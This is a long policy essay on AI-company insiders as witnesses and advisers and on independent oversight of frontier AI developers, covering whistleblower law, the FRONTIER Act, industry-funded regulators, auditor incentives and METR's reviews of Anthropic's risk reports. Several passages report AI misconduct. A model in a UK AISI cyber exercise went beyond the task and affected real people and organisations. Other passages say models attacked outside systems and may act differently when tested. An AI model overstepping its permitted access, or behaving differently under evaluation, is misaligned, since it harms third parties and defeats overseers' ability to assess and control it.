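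A warning that costs the speaker money is good evidence that they mean it, but they can still be wrong. People also have interests other than shares. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) calls for companies to submit to independent assessments, which is the kind of work METR does. He probably took the job because he believes in such assessments, but listeners should know where he works, just as they should know about an Anthropic employee's shares.

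Confidentiality rules keep some of the evidence from the public. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that staff who tried to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. If he was right, a lack of published warnings from a company is weak evidence that its researchers are unworried. Some secrecy is still justified, since a company should not publish instructions for getting past its own safeguards.

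The people who speak publicly are also unlikely to be typical. If 10,000 people worked on frontier AI and one in a thousand was alarmed enough each year to resign publicly, there would be ten such resignations a year even if the other 9,990 thought the danger was small. But people who think the work is too dangerous may never apply, which would make staff as a group less worried than they would otherwise be. These effects push in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. An outside organisation could learn more by surveying all the staff anonymously than by counting resignations.

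Similar backgrounds are mainly a problem when AI company staff act as advisers. Staff who studied the same subjects and move in the same circles can share a blind spot, and officials who admire them may adopt it. This is how cultural capture works. Von Knebel describes an EU expert group on AI guidelines that had only four ethicists among its 52 members. The group removed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens, and critics accused it of "ethics washing". Even if every member of such a panel were honest, its result could still favour industry because of who was left out.

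Employees also depend on their employer for much of what they know. A researcher who trains models may never see the results of tests for biological weapons risks, and a company may have security reasons for limiting what teams share with each other. Staff are therefore more reliable about their own team's work than about the company as a whole or its rivals.

### The exit agreements and the 2024 letter

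When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. He refused, risking nearly $2 million in vested shares, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the press reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares and released former staff from the promise.

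In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They also wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because those laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred risk-related criticism, to create anonymous channels to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to tolerate public disclosure if those channels failed.

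The letter's most useful testimony was about contracts, which journalists could obtain and read, so OpenAI could not dismiss the complaint as speculation. The letter did not reveal a dangerous model or a hidden accident. OpenAI changed its policy within weeks of Kokotajlo's departure. California later included some whistleblower protections in SB 53, though legislators had other reasons to do so and the letter may not have been decisive.

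### Staff petitions

AI company staff do not always agree with their employers. In September 2024, more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies asked Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, which several of their employers opposed. He later vetoed it. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, arguing that its non-profit should keep control of the business. The next month, OpenAI dropped its plan to end that control after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Those officials had legal power over the restructuring, so it is hard to tell how much the former employees influenced the decision.

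In early 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed the letter "We Will Not Be Divided", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI use. The Pentagon had just blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI still entered the partnership over which Kalinowski resigned.

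The largest of these petitions, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that senior executives signed it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted to prepare for a possible slowdown but did not ask for an immediate one, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Some individuals went further. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" (quoted in Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

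A few days later, the programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 signatures and listed Amodei, Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. That many signatures show that the worry extends well beyond a few dissidents, although many more employees at the companies did not sign. But top executives signed too, and Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their boss, so the letter is poor evidence of what staff would say against their employers' wishes.

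Anthropic and OpenAI took steps to pause some training that summer, partly because of such concerns and partly because their models had attacked outside systems. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. The letter had asked the government for tools to slow down, so it gave OpenAI no reason to hold back that model.

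### Coxon, Hubinger and Robinson

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research on training models, most of it at OpenAI. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his announcement, in which he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Coxon said OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought that Anthropic's staff had, but that they were racing to build superintelligence first because they trusted no one else to do it safely.

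He had been at Anthropic for four months, and his shares would have vested after six. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he had also criticised, so his warning probably went against his financial interest there too, which is good evidence that he was sincere. But he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. His warning was an adviser's forecast that competition would force the company to do so later.

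Coxon's most useful testimony was about what people said in private. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers expressed fear privately but chose their words carefully in the press to sound sensible. If that is true, they are understating their fears in public, while critics accuse their companies of fear-mongering. Coxon named no one and published no messages, so other employees' statements are very important for checking his account.

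Two of them backed him by name while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger leads its alignment science team, which studies how to make AI reliably pursue what people intend. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

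In that short post, Hubinger both reported what he knew and gave advice. He can say with authority what his colleagues believe and whether Anthropic has a plan, and his admission that it doesn't have one does not make the company look good. Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, vouches for his sincerity and says he was working on these problems long before large language models made money. Benton is sympathetic to Hubinger, but the timing of Hubinger's work is easy to check.

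Hubinger's job gives his 10 percent forecast much less authority than it gives his testimony. Five safe years would barely help anyone decide between that forecast and an estimate of 1 percent. If the risk over ten years were 10 percent, spread evenly, the chance of getting through the first five years safely would be about 95 percent, compared with about 99.5 percent if the risk were 1 percent.

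Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical answer was 5 percent when one group was asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when another group was asked about this happening specifically because humans lost control of AI. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, which includes it, so the wording of the question or differences between the groups evidently changed the answers a lot. The survey shows that Hubinger's worry is common in his field, but it can't confirm his number.

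Congress responded quickly. A week after Coxon resigned, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Reporter Courtney Rozen found that Democrats led the calls for new rules and a smaller number of Republicans joined them. She also reported that Senator Ted Cruz said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks, though Senate leaders had been working on it since at least July. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen welcomed the insiders' warnings but said that calling on companies to slow down voluntarily was not enough. No general safety law had passed by early December.

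David Robinson resigned from OpenAI a few weeks later. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay published in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he called the company's culture "broken" and said AI developers needed the rigour of nuclear power plants. His main argument, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), was that OpenAI works by trial and error, releasing models and fixing problems as they appear. He wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as models become more capable.

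Outsiders depend on reports like his to judge OpenAI's models, so his view of how carefully the company works deserves attention. Part of it is easy to verify, since OpenAI openly describes its method as "iterative deployment" and the attack on Hugging Face was public. His claim that the culture is broken is harder to check. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. An investigator could test both claims by comparing drafts of the reports with the published versions and asking whether any finding changed a launch date.

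### A seat at the table

People who worry about AI and still join a frontier developer often say that working there gives them influence over how AI is developed and governed. They reason that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever they do, and that governments listen to leading companies more than to academics or activists. On this view, it is better if some of those companies care about safety, because they can set an example for rivals and support good laws. Staff who care about safety can also argue for caution within each company.

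Governments listen to large companies, but this part of the argument relies on the unequal access that critics of regulatory capture object to. That inequality is a reason for safety-minded people to use the access while it exists, but also for governments to listen more to people outside the companies.

Whether giving an AI company a seat in policy discussions does any good depends on how the company uses it. Anthropic backed SB 53 when no other major developer did, which supports the argument for giving companies a seat. It also drafted a federal bill that would have been easier on developers than the FRONTIER Act in several important ways. To remain influential, a company also has to stay near the frontier by raising money and releasing ever more capable models, and each release pushes rivals to move faster.

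Influence inside a company can also disappear. In 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling superintelligence and promised it 20 percent of the company's computing power. The Next Web reports that OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after its two leaders left, and that two later safety teams also closed. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products."

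Staff often add that if they left, someone less careful would replace them. Benton says many of his former colleagues feel trapped by this. The point has some force, but it applies to the good they do as well as the harm. If a company would replace a departing safety researcher with someone nearly as capable, she does little harm by staying, but also little good. Someone who stays for this reason should believe she would be hard to replace in her safety work but easy to replace in whatever speeds up the race.

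### Bengio's call to leave

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, addressed these staff directly in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026). He argued that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected the claim that an American company must build self-improving AI before China or a less responsible rival does, arguing that no company or country is ready to build it safely.

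He offered his own history as a warning. For years he played down the arguments of colleagues who thought the work was unsafe, because he wanted to keep doing research he loved. He did not blame this on money. His example suggests that a rule about shareholdings would miss an important source of bias, a researcher's attachment to the work itself.

Bengio also has a stake in the outcome. He founded LawZero, a non-profit developing what he regards as safer AI, and told his readers that it lacked time and "people like you". He said Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. LawZero has no shareholders, so his conflict of interest is milder than an executive's, but he was recruiting from the companies he asked people to leave.

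He accepts that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public does, which is the best reason for staying. Some jobs also exist only inside the companies. In late 2025 Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design Claude's character (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). If Claude's values matter, somebody has to write them down, and a critic outside the company can only comment on the result.

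Marks said the companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Bengio quotes Coxon's description of an "atmosphere of almost resignation" at work, where people accept that the race is happening and focus on making their own part of it safe. People who think this way have a say but don't use it to argue against the race.

If every worried employee followed Bengio's advice, the companies would keep the staff who worry least, and the public would lose its best witnesses. Employees who leave can speak more freely, but they stop seeing new models, and their knowledge may be out of date within a year. The public is probably best served if some stay, with legal protection, while others take their knowledge to regulators and independent evaluators. Those who say they are staying to influence the company could make that claim testable by writing down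 in advance what would make them resign, such as the release of a model that failed the company's own safety test.

### Which safeguards help

The usual safeguards help with different roles.

| Safeguard | Role it makes safer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Witness | Retaliation is hard to prove |
| Disclosure of shareholdings | Adviser, and witness to a lesser extent | Reveals a conflict without removing it |
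| Recusal | Adviser, and any official who decides | May leave too few experts |
| Cooling-off period | Official who decides | Makes recruitment harder |
| Secondment to government | Adviser | The employee may stay loyal to the company |

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

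The law would probably not have protected Coxon, who did research on training and posted his warning on X. Robinson's job was closer to the law's definition, but a magazine is not a protected channel. The law has reason to favour officials, who can investigate a secret without spreading it. The 2024 letter proposed a sensible exception that would protect staff who go public after the official channels have failed.

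Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would cover contractors as well as employees, protect reports of serious dangers even when no law has been broken, and stop companies from using contracts to take those rights away. Congress had not passed the bill when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026, and they wanted Congress to expand the current proposals.

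Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee. She denies discriminating, and outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53 helps a little in such cases. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

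Advisers should disclose how many shares they own, when the shares vest, and whether the company can take them back. A company that can cancel an adviser's shares can pressure them even after they leave. US law already bars federal officials, including temporary ones, from working on matters that would affect their own investments, but it allows waivers, and David Sacks received one for his White House job. Critics who want Anthropic's employees to declare their shares should want the same scrutiny of him.

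Recusal is harder when few people understand the subject. If a panel on model security excluded everyone with shares in an AI company, it might have nobody left who had secured a frontier model. The panel could instead let these shareholders give evidence and answer questions, then ask them to leave before the other members agree on their advice.

Cooling-off periods make officials wait before joining a company they have regulated. Von Knebel cites evidence that commissioners who later take industry jobs become more supportive of industry in their last year in office. He also cites studies finding that companies often prefer to hire the tougher regulators, so the hope of a job does not always make an official lenient. An engineer who could earn $500,000 a year more at an AI developer than anywhere else would lose $1 million under a two-year ban, so she might never join a regulatory agency.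 A shorter ban, limited to companies whose cases she handled, would deter fewer recruits.

Under a secondment, an employee works for the government temporarily and then returns to the company. Britain, Singapore and Canada run such schemes. Secondees can teach officials a lot, but von Knebel warns that an agency may become more dependent on industry if the knowledge leaves with the employee. A secondee from Google could train inspectors and write down testing methods, but should stay out of any decision about Google or its rivals.

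None of this gives staff a public mandate, and aviation shows the danger of letting company employees make a regulator's decisions. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets Boeing employees certify much of the company's work on the agency's behalf. Von Knebel says this contributed to the failure to catch safety problems in the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of responding Boeing employees with this authority reported undue pressure.

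Giving staff the power to stop something is safer than giving them the power to approve it. If an engineer halts a test by mistake, the company may lose a few days, but if she wrongly approves a dangerous model, people who never dealt with the company may suffer. The companies that signed the White House commitment have promised some staff the authority to stop models from breaking into other systems. An engineer is more likely to use that authority if her manager needs the approval of the board's safety committee to fire her for it.

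## Independent oversight bodies and who pays for them

Boeing employees who certify their employer's aircraft have an obvious conflict of interest. An outside organisation avoids that conflict, but it may still rely on the company for its fees, its information and its permission to publish. A third-party evaluator is any organisation outside a developer that tests its models or audits its safety practices, and some have very little independence. Five questions help to tell how much an evaluator has:

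- Who appoints it?
- Who pays it?
- What access does it have a right to?
- Who decides what it can publish?
- Who can impose a sanction if it finds a problem?

The table applies them to six arrangements. The EU's AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute are public bodies. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would license private evaluators. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a self-regulatory organisation, which an industry funds to set and enforce rules for its members, usually under government supervision. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, has proposed competing private certifiers. METR, a non-profit, already has evaluators inside Anthropic.

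| Arrangement | Who appoints | Who pays | Access | Who publishes | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Taxpayers | Legal right | The Commission, within confidentiality rules | Fines and limits on sale in the EU |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | Taxpayers | By agreement | The institute | None |
| FRONTIER Act evaluators | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | Legal right | The developer, with redactions that officials can review | Penalties and emergency orders from officials |
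| Hassabis's body | Its own board, under federal oversight | AI companies | Voluntary at first | Not settled | Possibly exclusion from the market later |
| Ball's certifiers | The developer, from an authorised list | The developer | A condition of certification | Depends on the certifier | Loss of legal protection |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Mainly donors | By agreement | METR, though Anthropic can redact | None |

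### Public agencies

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $65 billion in revenue, 3 percent is nearly $2 billion, which is much harder to treat as a cost of doing business than the $1 million maximum fine under California's SB 53.

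The EU AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. But as Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, tools that a company builds purely for its own use remain largely outside the law. The EU AI Office is also more independent of AI companies than of politics. It answers to the European Commission, which wants a successful European AI industry.

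The UK AI Security Institute tests models but does not regulate them. It is part of a government department, and developers give it access voluntarily. In August 2026 it published a result that embarrassed both itself and Anthropic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had asked the company's Mythos 5 model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default.

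The institute could report this but could not order anyone to fix it, and a developer that disliked the report could decline to supply its next model. The closest American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has no more power. Mehta notes that it has no mandate to require reports of AI incidents or to take enforcement action over them.

Outside evaluators also often get less access than a company's own testers. Mehta suggests counting expert testing time as hours × independence × access, where access ranges from 0.2 for only sending prompts to 1.0 for examining the model's internals. With those weights, 1,000 hours of testing by a fully independent institute that can only send prompts would count as 200. If a company's own team had full access and scored 0.3 for independence (an invented figure), its 1,000 hours would count as 300. Mehta calls the access weights placeholders,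 but under this formula independence can't fully compensate for poor access.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would leave most of the testing to private organisations and have the government license them. It followed a 269-page discussion draft from June that also covered jobs and cybersecurity. Allison Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call reported that the draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

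Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the narrower bill on 23 July with four other sponsors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill went to two House committees the same day. Congress had not passed it by early December.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House of Representatives bill, sets three tiers, each adding duties to the one before. Revenue and spending are totals for the previous three years.

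| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has begun training a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed evaluator for continuing assessment |

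Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes sponsor Scott Franklin as saying that the bill covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. The spending tests make his claim mostly true of the expensive duties. But a developer has to exceed both financial thresholds to move up a tier, so a laboratory that had spent $20 billion and earned $40 million would not need an auditor.

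The bill would also let officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the rules to capable models below the compute threshold, including most of the Claude models released in 2026.

The auditor checks whether the company followed its own safety framework, while the evaluator, which the bill calls an "independent verification organization", judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. A company that followed a weak framework would satisfy the auditor but should fail the evaluator's assessment.

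The evaluator could see unredacted records and question staff, including about models the company uses only internally. At least every six months, it would send a report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company could not soften the findings before officials saw them. The company would have 14 days to explain how it planned to fix any problems, and the evaluator would then have seven days to say whether the plan was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Officials who thought it had hidden too much could ask Commerce to review the redactions.

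An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for 90 days at a time on a full written finding, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Anthropic's leaked draft would have required court approval before any block and let evaluators certify themselves.

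The evaluator would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and could cause a $10 trillion disaster. At a 0.1 percent chance of disaster, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes; at 1 percent, the expected loss is $100 billion and it fails. Nobody can yet measure such risks well enough to tell those two probabilities apart. Even with a perfect estimate, the benefits and the risk may fall on different people. The bill would therefore have a private firm, hired by the developer, make a judgement that belongs to the public, unless Commerce wrote detailed rules on how to make it.

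Commerce would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if the models it approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and recommended a good enough remedy that the developer ignored. This rule is sensible because it rewards evaluators for reporting problems in writing. But the bill would also protect them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims would need clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Some protection may be necessary, since few firms would accept unlimited liability for a disaster caused by someone else's model. But this much protection leaves the loss of the licence as the main deterrent, and Commerce might hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three evaluators existed.

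The bill would stop states from adding their own requirements for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The summary lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. States would keep their general laws and their child-protection rules, and their attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue over violations. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Peters, another sponsor, welcomed this as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork." A state that wanted stricter audits would have to persuade the Commerce Department to require them.

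### An industry-funded regulator

Hassabis based his July 2026 proposal for AI oversight on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Brokers pay for it, a federal agency approves its rules, and it can fine brokers or expel them from the business. According to Axios, Hassabis's version would be an industry-funded body that sets standards and reviews AI models before release. The reviews would be voluntary at first but could become a condition of selling a model. Altman wants an international forum instead, and Amodei wants a federal agency, although his Anthropic colleague Jack Clark called Hassabis's framework "excellent".

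A body like this could pay engineers close to what AI companies pay them, and could change a technical standard without waiting for Congress. But it would depend on the companies it supervised, which caused problems at FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in many leading Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. In 1996 the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that the association had failed to police those dealers, and that they had too much influence over it. The association agreed to spend $100 million on better supervision.

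Two outsiders caught the problem because the prices were public, and a government agency had the power to force a change. AI companies keep most of the evidence about their models private, so a lenient AI body might go unnoticed for much longer. An AI body would also have fewer members to balance one another. FINRA supervises more than 3,000 firms, whereas an AI body might have six. If membership were voluntary and the six paid equal shares, any company that left would take a sixth of the budget with it.

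### Certification in return for legal protection

Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that the government authorise several private certifiers, which would compete on cost and methods. Developers could choose whether to join. If a certifier found that a developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from tort liability (civil lawsuits for harm) when customers misused its models. If a customer used a certified model to steal money, the victims could still sue the customer.

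Ball proposes that certifiers examine whole companies instead of individual models, because developers update models almost weekly and use some only internally. Certifiers could also pass safety information between competing developers, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly.

He prefers this to a central regulator partly because he doubts a government agency could adapt fast enough. He also worries about capture. If companies tend to shape the rules that govern them, even without corruption, a single agency would probably come to reflect the interests of the largest companies.

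Competing certifiers would be harder to capture all at once, but a company that can choose among them needs only one to be lenient. Suppose each overseer independently has a 20 percent chance of being lenient. Under a single regulator, a careless developer has a 20 percent chance of lenient treatment. If the developer can choose among five certifiers, the chance that at least one is lenient is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent. If the government assigned certifiers at random, the developer's chance of getting a lenient one would again be 20 percent.

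Ball recognises the risk of a race to the bottom and proposes safeguards against it. The scheme would depend largely on the government's willingness to withdraw a certifier's authorisation. Without that, the public would be worse off than with no scheme, because victims would have lost some of their right to sue and gained little safety. *Regulatory Markets*, an earlier proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, relies on the same kind of supervision. As Mehta describes it, the government would audit licensed private regulators and set the outcomes they had to achieve.

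### When a company chooses and pays its auditor

Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for four more years. If it reports a serious problem, there is a 50 percent chance that the developer will replace it, which means an expected loss of $4 million in future fees. If it keeps quiet, it has a 5 percent chance of being found out and paying a $20 million penalty, an expected loss of $1 million. The auditor can therefore expect to be $3 million better off by keeping quiet, even if nobody offers it a bribe.

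These invented figures also suggest two remedies. If the government assigned auditors and paid them from a common fund, honest reporting would cost the auditor nothing. If officials repeated some of the auditor's tests and raised the chance of detection to 25 percent, staying silent would cost the auditor $5 million on average, more than honest reporting would.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested both remedies in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes their two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half the plants, chosen at random, went into a new system, and the rest carried on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system made several changes at once:

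- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit on particulates, the dust and soot in smoke, when 59 percent actually did. Many false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant's reading met the standard. The plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the usual differences between plants, and the worst polluters cut most. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the old system's false readings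 came largely from its incentives, and replacing dishonest auditors would not have been enough.

This is strong evidence that payment and selection matter, but the findings may not fully carry over to AI. A second engineer can check a pollution reading by testing the same chimney, using an agreed unit that doesn't exist for the risk that a model will escape its developer's control. A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested, though factory managers can similarly mislead inspectors by switching on their filters for an inspection.

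Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors to assign to them. If only three organisations can evaluate a frontier model, assigning them at random changes less, and rotating them often would waste what each had learned about a company's systems. Gujarat's plants also had reason to respond to honest reports because the state's pollution regulator could shut them down, whereas American AI developers face no comparable consequence from a critical evaluation.

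The experiment made all its changes at once, so it can't show whether central payment would work without the repeated readings. For AI, repeating the tests may be easier to adopt than central payment. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce order an extra assessment to reproduce an evaluator's findings, but the developer would still choose its evaluator, and the bill sets up no common fund. The bill would bar developers from tying an ordinary auditor's pay to the result, and bar developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other. It would leave detailed conflict-of-interest rules for licensed evaluators to Commerce.

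The companies that signed the White House commitment also hire their own auditors. In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, whose staff work inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, though Anthropic says pooled or government money would be better.

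Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It could survive without Anthropic's fees, but it advises other businesses on using AI, and a harsh report on Claude could be awkward for that business. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a similar problem with the energy company Enron, which paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other services in 2000, the year before Enron collapsed. Anthropic has a fair excuse for paying the evaluator directly for now, since no common fund exists and waiting for one would mean having no embedded evaluator. It could still commit to moving its money into a fund when other developers agree to do the same.

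### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, which shows that an outside evaluator can do this work without a legal mandate. It relies mainly on donations and has generally not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so it avoids the worst of the problem in Gujarat, though it still depends on the companies for access.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a *Risk Report* arguing that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had to trust its account of the company's tests.

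Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because of the limits of what the models could do, rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reassurance will not last, because Anthropic's models become more capable every few months. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

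The public could not check all of the evidence. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company also removed one incident entirely. Claude, which Anthropic had used to review the report, rated that incident among the most informative about alignment and argued that Anthropic could have published a less detailed account. Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair. A company can have good security reasons for a redaction, but in this case Anthropic alone decided whether its reasons were sufficient.

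Anthropic also had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR did not change any conclusions after hearing the company's comments. Even an unused veto is a problem because an evaluator may write more cautiously to avoid a veto, and the public might never hear of a review a company blocked.

METR's access depended each time on what Anthropic was willing to offer. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company supplied redacted and unredacted drafts and other material. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access to internal models and private information. The October review that followed was based on a single document.

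In November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered a different part of the August report, on AI that automates research. This time Anthropic had shared extensive private data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact private information, but METR could say when it had done so and whether the missing information mattered. Better access may not be the only reason METR could challenge a specific decision by the company in the later review, since the two reviews covered different risks.

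In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, as it announced on the 15th in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The October reviewers had narrower access. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

A month earlier, the newsletter writer SE Gyges had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that such an arrangement could not work because METR was too close to Anthropic and had too few staff, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges pointed out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

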